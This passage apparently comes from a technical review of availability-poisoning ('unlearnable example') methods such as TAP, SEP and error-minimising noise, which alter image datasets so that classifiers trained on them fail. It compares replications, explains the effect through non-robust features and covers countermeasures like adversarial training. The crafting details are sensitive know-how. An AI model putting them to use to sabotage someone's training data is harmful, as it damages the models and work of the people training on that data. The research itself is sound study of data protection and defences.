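Fowl and colleagues put the uncertainty of each figure below 0.3 percentage points, but this probably covers only repeated training on the same protected photos. Crafting the photos again can change the result by more. Their code notes warn that the untargeted attack is "more brittle" and depends much more on the random starting perturbation than the class-targeted one does. They offer one of their best untargeted datasets for download and recommend particular random seeds for making new ones. The untargeted version's one-point advantage on CIFAR-10 may therefore be luck, and an owner who can release photos only once has good reason to prefer the class-targeted version.

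The case for class targeting is much stronger on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photos in 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy fell from 66.56% to 36.63% with the untargeted version and to 1.45% with the class-targeted one. The untargeted version would be useless as protection, since the trainer keeps more than half of the original accuracy.

ImageNet has many similar classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds, which probably explains much of this gap. An untargeted attack on a photo of a husky only has to produce some wrong answer, and the easiest one is usually a similar breed. One husky might get features of a malamute and the next one features of an Eskimo dog, which are largely features that huskies have too. The trainer's network still learns roughly what huskies look like, and because the false features vary from photo to photo, they don't predict the label well. The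 class-targeted version gives all huskies the features of the same wrong class, so the network can rely on them. It's unclear whether the similarity of the classes or the inconsistency of the false features matters more. Running the class-targeted attack with a closely related breed as the target for each breed could settle this.

On CIFAR-10, both versions push accuracy below the 10% of random guessing, but researchers disagree about whether that is a strength. In the PIL paper, Liu and colleagues sort earlier papers into those that want accuracy as low as possible, including the TAP paper, and those that want it close to random guessing. They prefer the second standard, because a network that is wrong more often than chance must have learned something from the photos. By that standard, 7.25% is no better than 12.75%, since both are equally far from 10%. The objection has some force against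 TAP, since Fowl and colleagues found that the same photos are useful for training once they carry the labels of the wrong classes. Still, either accuracy is low enough for an owner who only wants the trainer's model to fail.

### Choices that can weaken the perturbation

**Number of steps.** Adversarial examples had failed as protection before TAP, when Huang and colleagues tried them in their paper on error-minimising noise. According to Liu and colleagues, examples made with 20 steps of PGD did not mislead networks during training, but examples made with 250 steps did. With eight restarts, the 250-step version takes 2,000 gradient calculations per photo, compared with 20 for the earlier one. The crafting model can misclassify a photo after a few steps, and the remaining steps presumably change it enough for other networks to misclassify it too.

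But the number of steps probably isn't the full explanation. In the workshop paper, Fowl and colleagues also tested the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step. The alternatives to PGD produced effective perturbations too, although PGD did best. It is safest to conclude that many steps help and that 20 may not be enough, but not that protection suddenly appears at some number of steps. Owners will probably be tempted to use a single restart, which cuts the time to about an eighth, but according to the code notes this may weaken the perturbation.

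When Chen and colleagues reduced the perturbation budget to 2/255, a quarter of the usual size, a ResNet-18 trained on TAP photos reached 41.35% accuracy on clean photos, and a VGG-16 reached 52.22%. They had also halved the number of restarts to compare TAP fairly with their own method. That may explain a small part of the lost protection, but most of it must come from the smaller budget. An owner who wants changes that are invisible even on close inspection can't expect protection as strong as at 8/255.

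**Crafting model.** The owner doesn't have to guess the trainer's architecture, as the results for the five networks show, and Fowl and colleagues report crafting effective perturbations on various networks. Getting a trained model is harder. A private person without enough clean labelled photos to train one could use someone else's, as the published code does for ImageNet. That model needs suitable classes, because the owner can only push a photo towards a class the model was trained to recognise.

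Each photo needs its own search, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of photos. According to the code notes, ImageNet is divided into 52 parts of 25,000 photos, each taking an estimated one to three days even with a single restart. One machine processing the parts in turn would need two to five months, and the finished dataset takes up more than 200 gigabytes.

### Self-ensemble protection

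A crafting model is one network at the end of its training. The trainer's network passes through thousands of earlier states, and what it learns in them affects where it ends up. Chen and colleagues therefore look for perturbed photos that a network would misclassify at every stage of its training. Their method, self-ensemble protection (SEP), keeps TAP's class-targeted update and changes where the gradient comes from:

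1. Train one ResNet-18 on clean photos for 120 epochs, and save 15 or 30 copies of it at regular intervals.
2. For each photo, compute the gradient of the loss on the assigned wrong class for every saved copy, and add the gradients up.
3. Move the pixels according to the sign of the sum, project and repeat, 30 times in total.

To check whether copies of a single network differ enough for this to help, Chen and colleagues compared the gradients that different copies give for the same photo. They measured similarity with the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was close to 0, about as low as between networks with different architectures. A perturbation's success against one copy is therefore weak evidence that it will work against the others, so including them adds information and requires almost no extra training.

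The full method has two refinements. The first, feature alignment, replaces the label as the target. The last layer before a network's answer describes each photo with a list of numbers, its features, and a well-trained network gives photos of the same class very similar lists. SEP moves each dog photo towards the average list of its assigned class:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{k}\ \big\|\,h_k(x+\delta)-\bar h_k(g(y))\,\big\|$$

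Here $h_k(x+\delta)$ is the list that copy $k$ produces for the protected photo, and $\bar h_k(g(y))$ is the average of the lists it produces for all clean photos of the wrong class. The second refinement, variance reduction, takes small trial steps with randomly chosen copies before each real step to keep the search from settling on a poor solution.

Chen and colleagues compared the variants on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where TAP can still be improved. All rows except the last use about the same amount of computation.

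| Method | Clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|
| TAP, 1,000 steps against one network | 41.35 |
| SEP, 30 steps against 30 saved copies | 19.92 |
| SEP with feature alignment | 16.91 |
| SEP with both refinements | 14.68 |
| 30 steps against 30 separately trained networks | 16.32 |

Most of the gain comes from the saved copies. It is evidently better for the owner to spread a fixed number of gradient calculations over many states of a network than to use them all on the final one. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the advantage is small (4.73% for SEP and 6.25% for TAP).

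SEP does not transfer to every network at the smaller budget. On CIFAR-100 at 2/255, it held a ResNet-18 to 21.16% accuracy, but a VGG-16 still reached 66.73%, so the protection would have had little effect on a trainer who chose that network. Still, the overall improvement on TAP seems real. SEP also clearly beat TAP in the 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, which tested both methods against the same trainer at 8/255, and its perturbations took 7.4 hours to craft, compared with 11 for TAP.

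### Why replications disagree

Other groups have repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation limit of 8/255, and their results differ widely. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) reports an accuracy close to the original figure, while Ye and colleagues measured one about four times as high in 2025. The last two rows come from the PIL paper, which used the official TAP code.

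| Experiment | Trained on clean photos (%) | Trained on TAP photos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues, 2021, class-targeted | 94.56 | 7.25 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 94.59 | 6.94 |
| Ye and colleagues, 2025 | 94.11 | 29.85 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026, with cropping and flipping | 91.45 | 19.11 |
| The same without cropping and flipping | 83.93 | 35.90 |

A lack of augmentation is unlikely to explain the 2025 result, even though the 2026 tests show that it can nearly double accuracy after training on perturbed photos. In those tests, clean training without augmentation reached only about 84% accuracy. Ye and colleagues reached 94.11% on clean photos, so they almost certainly used augmentation.

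The training used by Ye and colleagues was not more resistant to perturbations in general, either. DeepConfuse reduced accuracy to 18.51% in their tests, compared with 31.10% in the 2021 comparison. On 100 classes of ImageNet, TAP reduced accuracy to 1.20%, barely above chance. TAP did poorly only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where they measured 33.75% and the 2023 paper only 3.94%. This makes the perturbations a more likely cause than the training. Ye and colleagues took their set-up, including how they produced the protected photos, from *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark created because differing set-ups make these methods hard to compare. That set-up may produce weaker TAP perturbations for the small CIFAR images than the original code does, for instance by using fewer restarts. This would explain the pattern, but it is a guess that the published figures can't confirm.

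The training routine is a more likely explanation for the 2026 result than the perturbations, because those came from the official code and a long crafting run. In 2023, Liu and colleagues spent only 0.63 hours on crafting, presumably on faster hardware, and still got stronger protection. Both groups trained for 100 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1. The 2023 group divided the rate by ten at epochs 60, 75 and 90, while the 2026 group lowered it gradually. The 2023 group also used five times as much weight decay, which steadily pulls all parameters towards zero.

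Either difference could matter. Chen and colleagues, whose routine resembles the one from 2023, noticed that protection methods differed clearly only after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 75. In the 2026 tests, accuracy after training on TAP photos also varied with the augmentation, from 11.64% to 35.90% across nine settings, but no setting brought it down to the original 7%.

TAP's success on CIFAR-10 doesn't fully carry over to other datasets, even within one set-up. In the 2023 paper, training on TAP photos lowered accuracy from 63.07% to 17.55% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and from 75.35% to 20.21% on MiniImageNet, which has 100. Both results are still far above the 0.5% and 1% expected from random guessing.

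An owner can't choose the trainer's learning rate or weight decay, so the spread in the table is a better guide to what TAP achieves on CIFAR-10 than the original 7.25%. Even the worst figure, 35.90%, is less than half of what the same network reached on clean photos. Finding out how much of the spread comes from crafting rather than training would require running all of these training routines on one fixed set of TAP photos.

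## Reading the training run: failure to converge or convergence to the wrong rule

Networks trained on photos protected with TAP converge, but to the wrong rule. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, the networks fitted the protected photos almost perfectly, and further tests showed fairly precisely what the networks had learned. Ye and colleagues, however, write that such models do not converge. They partly mean something different by "converge", but they also have a different idea of how protected photos should affect training.

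### How closely the networks fit TAP photos

Fowl and colleagues checked how well networks fit the protected photos because TensorClog and error-minimising noise were meant to keep a network from training on the photos at all. They trained five architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10 photos protected with TAP. Training accuracy was between 99.94% and 99.99%. The ResNet-18, at 99.99%, got about 5 of the 50,000 protected photos wrong. On the clean versions of the same photos, the five networks scored between 6.15% and 10.98%.

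This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training photos and does worse on new ones. Each network's accuracy on the clean versions of its training photos was within 0.25 percentage points of its accuracy on clean photos it had never seen, so training on the protected version of a photo didn't help the network classify the clean version any better than a new photo.

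Removing the perturbation changes each pixel value by at most 8 steps, but it usually turns a correct classification into a wrong one. Fowl and colleagues point out that clean photos are therefore adversarial examples for a network trained on TAP photos. The perturbation must contain something that the network learns as a sign of the class, because the size of the change cannot explain the errors. Random noise within the same limit lowered clean accuracy by only about four points.

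### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that that something could be non-robust features, the faint and easily reversed patterns described earlier. They argue that ordinary photos contain many of these features and that they predict the class very well. A robust feature, such as the outline of a dog's head, survives any perturbation within the budget. Training only for accuracy doesn't favor either kind, so the network uses both.

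Ilyas and colleagues' main experiment turns adversarial examples into training data. They perturb each photo until a trained network assigns it to another class, then label it with that class. The labels look wrong to a person, but new networks trained on these photos still classify clean ones surprisingly well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two datasets they made this way. In one, they chose the new class at random, so only the faint features predicted the label. In the other, the new class depended on the original one, so the visible content predicted the label too. Class-targeted TAP produces the same kind of photo as the second dataset but keeps the original labels.

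The theory has critics. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are as useful as natural features. If they were, a network should be able to build good general representations from them alone. This objection matters little for TAP, which only needs an ordinary classifier to pick up the patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* raises a more relevant objection, arguing that some adversarial examples contain no features of another class and only exploit a blind spot in one network's parameters. If most TAP perturbations were of this kind, a different network would learn little from them about other classes.

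### What the wrong rule is

Fowl and colleagues tested this in several ways, most simply by looking at which mistakes the networks made. A network that had learned ship features from photos labelled "dog" should call clean ships dogs, while one that had learned nothing would make mistakes in no particular pattern. Networks trained on images with class-targeted perturbations confused exactly the pairs of classes that the perturbations had linked.

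They then repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They left the TAP photos unchanged but replaced each label with the class that the crafting model predicted for the perturbed photo. If the perturbations contain real features under the wrong labels, this should restore much of the lost accuracy. The figures are clean accuracies in per cent.

| Photos and labels used for training | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
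|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP photos, original labels | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| TAP photos, crafting model's probabilities as labels | 75.88 | 75.69 | 73.57 | 70.26 | 69.46 |
| TAP photos, crafting model's top class as label | 74.95 | 78.98 | 77.72 | 78.55 | 74.33 |
| House-number photos, crafting model's top class as label | 31.13 | 30.19 | 40.71 | 40.31 | 34.18 |

The last row is a control, because a new network might learn how the crafting model divides up images from its labels alone, even if the photos contained no useful features. Fowl and colleagues had the crafting model label photos of house numbers, which show none of the ten classes, and trained on those. Accuracy reached 30% to 41%, so the labels do carry some information, but not enough to explain the 74% to 79% that the same kind of label gave with TAP photos.

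The relabelled photos are still clearly worse training data than clean ones, which gave the ResNet-18 an accuracy of 94.56%. Relabelling is also impractical as a way around the protection, because the trainer would need the model used to craft the perturbations.

In another version of the experiment, Fowl and colleagues used class-targeted perturbations, relabelled each photo as its target class, and then removed every photo of a cat. The trained network could still recognise clean cats. Given the class shift used on CIFAR-10, it must have learned what cats look like from airplane photos with faint cat features. But it also learned visible features, since it tended to classify clean frogs as trucks, the label given to the perturbed frog photos.

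An experiment with a different crafting model gives further support. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on features that a small perturbation can reverse, so perturbations computed on such a network should contain few of those features. When Fowl and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the crafting model, the perturbations gave almost no protection, and an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed photos reached 81.79% accuracy on clean ones.

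Non-robust features therefore explain TAP well, but a photo doesn't become protective just because other networks misclassify it. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) also tested attacks that recolour and slightly warp a photo as well as changing its pixels, without the usual limit on each pixel. Four networks trained on clean photos misclassified between 84% and 100% of the altered photos, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the altered photos had 80.00% accuracy on clean ones. This is probably because, as with untargeted TAP on ImageNet, the false features don't consistently appear with the same label.

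### A worked example

A model small enough to calculate by hand shows how training can succeed completely and still produce a useless rule. Suppose there are only two classes, dogs and ships. An image of a dog has one visible feature with the value 0.5, and 3,072 pixels that each carry a faint signal of +4/255. An image of a ship has the same values with the opposite signs. With a budget of 8/255, the owner can reverse every faint signal and leave the visible feature alone:

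$$\text{clean dog: } c = (0.5,\ +\tfrac{4}{255},\ \ldots,\ +\tfrac{4}{255}) \qquad \text{protected dog: } u = (0.5,\ -\tfrac{4}{255},\ \ldots,\ -\tfrac{4}{255})$$

The model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "ship". All weights start at zero, and the loss is cross-entropy.

For a protected dog, each gradient step adds a positive multiple of $u$ to the weights. A protected ship adds the same thing, because its values and its label both have the opposite sign. After any number of steps the weights are therefore $a\,u$, where $a$ is a positive number that grows during training. The scores follow directly:

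$$\text{protected dog: } a\,(u\cdot u) = a\left(0.25 + 3{,}072\cdot\left(\tfrac{4}{255}\right)^2\right) = +1.006\,a$$

$$\text{clean dog: } a\,(u\cdot c) = a\left(0.25 - 3{,}072\cdot\left(\tfrac{4}{255}\right)^2\right) = -0.506\,a$$

The model gives every protected dog image a positive score and every clean dog image a negative one. The signs are reversed for ships, so the model classifies all protected images correctly and all clean ones incorrectly.

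| $a$ | Loss on protected images | Length of the gradient | Loss on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.312 | 0.27 | 0.978 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 5.07 |

The training loss goes to zero and the gradient shrinks, so the optimisation has converged. But the loss on clean images keeps rising, because the model assigns increasingly high probability to its wrong answers.

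Each pixel's faint signal contributes only about 0.00025 to the score, but together the 3,072 signals contribute 0.756, three times as much as the visible feature. With only 1,000 pixels, the visible feature would outweigh them and the model would classify clean images correctly. The protection also requires the perturbation to reverse these signals. With a budget of 4/255, the owner could only erase them, and the model would then learn from the visible feature and classify every clean image correctly. Real photos contain signals of many different strengths, so halving the budget weakens the protection less. For class-targeted TAP on CIFAR-10, halving the budget raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 7.25% to 23.79%.

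A model that used only the visible feature would also fit the protected images perfectly, and it would work on clean ones. Gradient descent reaches the other solution because using the reversed pixels lowers the loss faster. The example also reproduces the relabelling result. If the trainer swaps the two labels, the weights become $-a\,u$, and a clean dog scores +0.506 $a$, which is correct.

The example illustrates a mechanism but doesn't prove that TAP works this way, because deep networks aren't linear and photos of the same class differ from one another. Perturbed photos do contain a strong linear signal, though. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, a linear model could fit 82.48% of CIFAR-10 photos with error-maximising perturbations (the family that includes TAP), compared with 46.53% of clean photos.

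### A measure of halted learning

Ye and colleagues instead want photos from which a network learns nothing, whatever the task, because an owner can't know what task a trainer will use them for. They say this would happen if the updates moved the parameters in directions that leave the loss unchanged, or if the updates were so small that the loss barely changed. They consider only the second condition realistic, since gradient descent is designed to move the parameters in directions that reduce the loss.

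Their measure, sharpness-aware learnability (SAL), captures how much the training loss could change if one layer's parameters changed slightly:

$$\mathrm{SAL}(\theta_l, r, t) = \max_{\|v\|\le r}\ \big|\mathcal{L}(\theta_l+v;\,\mathcal{D}_{tr})-\mathcal{L}(\theta_l;\,\mathcal{D}_{tr})\big|$$

Here $\theta_l$ denotes the parameters of layer $l$ after epoch $t$, and $\mathcal{D}_{tr}$ is the training set. The other layers stay frozen while a ten-step search looks for the change $v$, no longer than $r = 0.05$, that affects the loss most. The value is high when the loss surface around the current parameters is steep and low when it is flat.

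To turn this into one number per dataset, they proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on clean photos and calculate SAL for its layers after every epoch.
2. Sort the values of each epoch into a high and a low cluster, and average the cluster centres over all epochs. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gives a threshold of 2.57. Parameters with a SAL above it count as learnable.
3. Train the same network on protected photos and count its learnable parameters with the same threshold.
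4. Divide the average count per epoch in the protected run by the average count in the clean run. The result is the unlearnable distance.

The name is confusing because a lower unlearnable distance means the photos are more unlearnable. On CIFAR-10, the average count was 3.32 for clean photos and 5.44 for TAP photos, so TAP's unlearnable distance is 5.44 / 3.32, or 1.639. Error-minimising noise scored 0.187 and the one-pixel shortcut 0.157. DeepConfuse scored 0.301, Yu and colleagues' hand-made patches 0.343, and robust error-minimising noise 0.464.

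From this, Ye and colleagues conclude that TAP is an effective attack on a classifier but doesn't produce true unlearnable examples. With the other methods, the number of learnable parameters drops soon after training starts. With TAP it stays high throughout, which they describe as the parameters continuing to update without the model converging.

### Whether the two papers conflict

The claim that the training loss fails to settle is wrong for the TAP photos that Fowl and colleagues made. Ye and colleagues report neither the training loss nor the training accuracy of their own TAP run. That run may have been unusual, since its clean accuracy was 29.85%, but their method doesn't establish that its loss failed to settle.

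If the claim is about reaching a useful solution, it is true of TAP, but also of error-minimising noise and the one-pixel shortcut. Elsewhere in their paper, Ye and colleagues describe a TAP-trained network as "continuously learning erroneous features". This is very close to Fowl and colleagues' own account, so the two papers largely agree on what happens to a network trained on TAP photos.

Ye and colleagues interpret the other methods' low SAL scores as a sign that training fails, but a flat loss surface, like a vanishing gradient, can also mean that the network has already fitted the photos. In the worked example, SAL falls from 0.025 at the start to about 0.000002 at $a = 10$ only because training has succeeded. Error-minimising noise makes photos very easy to fit, so SAL would also drop rapidly if the optimisation converged quickly.

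In the worked example, a clean image and a protected one have the same length ($c\cdot c = u\cdot u = 1.006$), so training on clean images would produce the same losses, gradients and SAL values at every step as training on protected ones. The unlearnable distance would be exactly 1, the score of unprotected photos, even though clean accuracy is 100% after training on clean images and 0% after training on protected ones. No measure that uses only the loss on the training photos could distinguish the two runs.

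Published unlearnable distances do not always match clean accuracy. A lower distance should mean that the photos are harder to learn from, but on 100 classes of ImageNet, TAP and error-minimising noise both reduced clean accuracy to 1.20% with distances of 2.269 and 0.011 respectively. All the other methods also had distances above 1 on that dataset, with clean accuracies between 3.3% and 5.0%. Adversarial training lowered the distance for error-minimising noise from 0.187 to 0.120, yet in separate tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, it raised clean accuracy on photos with this noise from 24.56% to 85.64%.

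The ranking also depends on the architecture. For a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, error-minimising noise scored 1.573, the one-pixel shortcut 0.818 and TAP 0.584. TAP had the lowest of these three scores, although it had the highest for a ResNet-18. Ye and colleagues accept that unlearnability depends on the model as well as the data. This makes it hard for an image owner to choose a method by this measure, because the owner doesn't know the trainer's architecture.

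However, the measure does reflect something real, as a 2023 experiment by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues shows. They trained a ResNet-18 on protected photos and froze everything except its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. They then fitted a new last layer on 5,000 clean photos and measured clean accuracy. If the frozen layers had learned nothing useful, accuracy should be no higher than with layers left at their random starting values.

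| Photos used to train the frozen part | Clean accuracy with a new last layer (%) |
|---|---|
| None (random starting values) | 35.97 |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 34.09 |
| Error-minimising noise, separate for each photo | 39.56 |
| Hand-made patches | 43.31 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 47.70 |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73 |
| TAP | 69.99 |

These figures are for the best epoch of each run. With TAP, the features improved throughout training, while the network's ordinary clean accuracy was below chance. The network had learned to tell the classes apart but assigned them the wrong labels. The network trained on error-minimising noise had hardly any useful features to recover.

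This supports Ye and colleagues' distinction, if not their explanation of it. TAP photos leave more usable knowledge in a network than error-minimising noise does, which matters to an owner who wants a trainer to learn nothing, but less to one who only wants the trainer's classifier to fail. The trainer also gains little in practice, since a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on only 5,000 clean photos, a tenth of CIFAR-10, reached 82.30% accuracy in Fowl and colleagues' tests.

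### The early peak in clean accuracy

In real networks, the wrong rule takes a few epochs to take over, whereas the model in the worked example gets clean images wrong from the first step. In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured clean accuracy throughout 100 epochs of training on class-targeted TAP photos they had made with the official code.

| Perturbation | Highest clean accuracy (%) | Final clean accuracy (%) |
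|---|---|---|
| TAP | 57.30 | 8.15 |
| Error-minimising noise, separate for each photo | 33.77 | 32.83 |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 33.22 | 19.19 |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 66.58 | 11.64 |
| Four flat patches of colour, one pattern per class | 24.51 | 11.45 |

On TAP photos, a model whose training stopped after epoch 8 would be seven times as accurate as one trained for the full run. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge protection methods by the highest clean accuracy during training instead of the final one.

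Training loss fell below 0.5 by epoch 10 for nearly 85% of the 25 kinds of perturbation tested, so a falling loss is normal for protected photos. The sooner the loss fell below 0.5, the lower the peak generally was. This makes sense if the network learns from the picture and the perturbation at the same time, and stops learning from the picture once the perturbation alone is enough to predict the label. TAP's high peak suggests that its false features take longer to learn than a simple shortcut.

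Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, saw the same turning point with robust error-minimising noise. For about three epochs, a ResNet-18 improved on both protected and clean photos. Then its training accuracy rose sharply while its accuracy on clean photos fell. The average gradient in one of the early layers also dropped to a low level much faster than in training on clean photos.

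To find out which layers learn the wrong rule, they trained another ResNet-18 on clean photos. They copied its first two blocks of layers into one new network and its last two into another, froze the copied blocks, and trained the rest on protected photos. The network with the copied early layers did better on clean photos, which suggests that the perturbation mostly damages the early layers and that later layers can't correct this. Dang and colleagues used this finding to build a countermeasure that slows learning in the early layers first.

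Ye and colleagues found a related pattern in a tiny classifier with 12 inputs and 10 outputs, trained on data with a one-pixel-style shortcut. Its parameters first moved towards the solution for clean data and then drifted away. Here clean accuracy declines while the training loss keeps falling, whereas the loss would stay high if the run were failing to optimise.

Held-out photos from the same protected collection can't show a trainer when a model's accuracy on clean photos peaks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that even an unsuspecting trainer would stop at the right time by following the common practice of keeping the version that does best on held-out photos, but this wouldn't work if those photos were protected too. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* reports that, for five methods including error-minimising and autoregressive noise, accuracy was at least 99.98% on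 held-out protected photos but between 10.02% and 15.27% on clean ones. A trainer who relied on the protected photos would keep a late version of the model and think it was excellent.

### Telling the cases apart

A trainer can expose the problem by testing the model on a few clean photos. Out of 20, a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 photos would classify about 19 correctly, and one trained on TAP photos would get one or two right. Even without clean photos, the trainer can recognise an optimisation failure by the training loss. A network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.3, so a loss that stays there shows that the network hasn't learned to tell the classes apart.

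The table below compares such failures with the designs discussed so far, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The numbers in the updates column are unlearnable distances, which only roughly indicate how active training remains.

| Training run | Training loss | Updates | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photos | Falls close to zero | Shrink as the loss settles (1 by definition) | Rises to about 94% |
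| TAP | Falls close to zero, with 99.99% of photos fitted | Stay active for longer (1.639) | Peaks at 57% and ends at 6% to 8%, or at about 30% in Ye and colleagues' run |
| Error-minimising noise, separate for each photo | Falls close to zero, usually fast | Fade early (0.187) | Peaks at about 34% and ends at 20% to 33% |
| Hand-made shortcuts | Falls close to zero, usually fast | Fade early (0.157 for one pixel, 0.343 for patches) | Peak varies widely; mostly ends at 10% to 25% |
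| Vanishing gradient, as TensorClog intends | Should stay high | Should be close to zero | Should stay near 10%, but tests found 48% and 84% |
| Real failure, learning rate far too low | Stays near 2.3 | Tiny from the start | About 10% |
| Real failure, learning rate far too high | Jumps around or grows | Large and erratic | About 10% |

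## Testing the protection against a trainer who tries to undo it

A trainer whose model fails on clean photos can alter the protected photos before training, or change the training so that the network relies less on the perturbation. Against TAP on CIFAR-10, several such countermeasures raise a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean photos to between 80% and 92%.

Most countermeasures reduce accuracy somewhat even when the training photos are clean, so a network trained on protected photos with a countermeasure should be compared with one trained on clean photos with the same countermeasure. If both reach 85% accuracy, the perturbation no longer protects the photos, and the countermeasure accounts for the nine-point drop from the usual 94%. The networks in these tests all start from random parameters, without the advantage of pre-training.

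### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the trainer perturbs every batch of photos against the current network before using it for an update:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{|\delta^a_i|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i+\delta^a_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the owner's perturbation, which is already in the released photo, and $\delta^a_i$ is the one the trainer adds with PGD. The radius ρ limits the trainer's perturbation just as ε limits the owner's. The network can lower this loss only by using features that survive the trainer's perturbation.

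The radius can be much smaller than the owner's budget, as the earlier two-class example shows. There the owner used the full 8/255 to turn each faint signal in a dog image from +4/255 to −4/255. Under adversarial training, the weights end up roughly proportional to what the trainer's perturbation leaves of each feature, so the score of a clean dog is a positive multiple of

$$0.5\,(0.5-\rho)\;-\;3{,}072\cdot\tfrac{4}{255}\left(\tfrac{4}{255}-\rho\right)$$

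Without adversarial training this is −0.506, as before. It rises to −0.132 at a radius of 2/255 and to +0.055 at 3/255, where the model starts to classify clean dogs correctly. At 4/255 the trainer cancels the false signals completely, and the model learns the visible feature.

*Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) and *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) report results for real networks under the same conditions. The table below gives clean accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The row for stable noise comes from the first paper and the others from the second. The last three rows are perturbations that owners designed to resist adversarial training.

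| Protection | Ordinary training | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66 | 93.74 | 92.37 | 89.51 |
| TAP | 22.51 | 92.16 | 90.53 | 88.02 |
| Error-minimising noise | 13.20 | 22.08 | 71.43 | 88.62 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 22.93 | 30.00 | 30.04 | 48.16 |
| Stable error-minimising noise | 13.0 | 12.16 | 11.49 | 31.92 |
| Min-max-min noise | 12.71 | 14.71 | 15.38 | 23.12 |

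The countermeasure easily undoes TAP's protection. A radius of one step on the 0 to 255 scale brings accuracy to within two points of the accuracy from training on clean photos, and the countermeasure itself lowers accuracy by only about one point. This fits the explanation that TAP works through non-robust features, which a tiny perturbation can reverse. Error-minimising noise still protects at the smallest radius, but at 4/255 it protects no better than TAP.

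Other groups mostly agree. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained with a radius of 8/255 and reached 85.32% accuracy on TAP photos, compared with 87.16% on clean ones. But Dang and colleagues measured 73.84% on TAP photos and 88.23% on clean ones at 4/255, so some protection may survive under certain training routines.

The main drawback of adversarial training is computing time, because every update needs several extra gradient calculations. Dang and colleagues found that it took an average of 5.3 hours across six networks on TAP photos, compared with 0.74 hours for ordinary training. It also fails against perturbations that ignore the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached only 11.77% accuracy against the one-pixel shortcut, presumably because the trainer's few steps cannot undo a change in pixel value that may be as large as 255.

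### Perturbations that resist adversarial training

An owner who expects adversarial training can include it in the crafting. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* extends error-minimising noise in this way:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{|\delta^a_i|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i+\delta^a_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

The owner simulates a trainer who perturbs the photos to raise the loss, adjusts the protective noise to lower it again, and trains a network $f$ on the result. The noise therefore has to keep the photos easy to fit even after the trainer has perturbed them. This limited a ResNet-18 to 48.16% accuracy at a radius of 4/255, but crafting the noise for CIFAR-10 took 22 hours.

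Liu and colleagues found that part of this computation weakens the protection. The original algorithm uses adversarial perturbations both when it updates the network and when it updates the noise. When they kept the perturbations only in the noise update, a trained model reached 88.28% accuracy, so the protection was gone. Keeping them only in the network update reduced accuracy to 37.90%, which is stronger protection than the full algorithm's 46.72% in the same test. Their stable error-minimising noise uses a random perturbation instead of an adversarial one in the noise update. It protects even better and takes six hours to craft.

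Fang and colleagues changed the order of the steps. They first compute noise that makes the photos easy for the current network, and then train that network adversarially on the result, which they consider closer to what a real trainer does. They also add a penalty to the network's loss,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(f(x)_k-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $f(x)_k$ is the probability the network gives class $k$ for a clean photo. The penalty is zero if all classes are equally likely, so it pushes the network towards guessing on clean photos. It puts part of the owner's real goal, poor clean accuracy, back into an objective that had left it out.

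An earlier design, ADVIN, uses wrong features, as TAP does. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, reasoned that an adversarially trained network would ignore non-robust features, so the perturbation must contain robust ones. They therefore train the crafting model adversarially, alongside the perturbation. They also compared five ways of choosing the wrong class. The two that gave all photos of a class the same wrong class worked, while choosing at random, or photo by photo from the crafting model's predictions, did not. This is further evidence that false features must appear consistently with one label.

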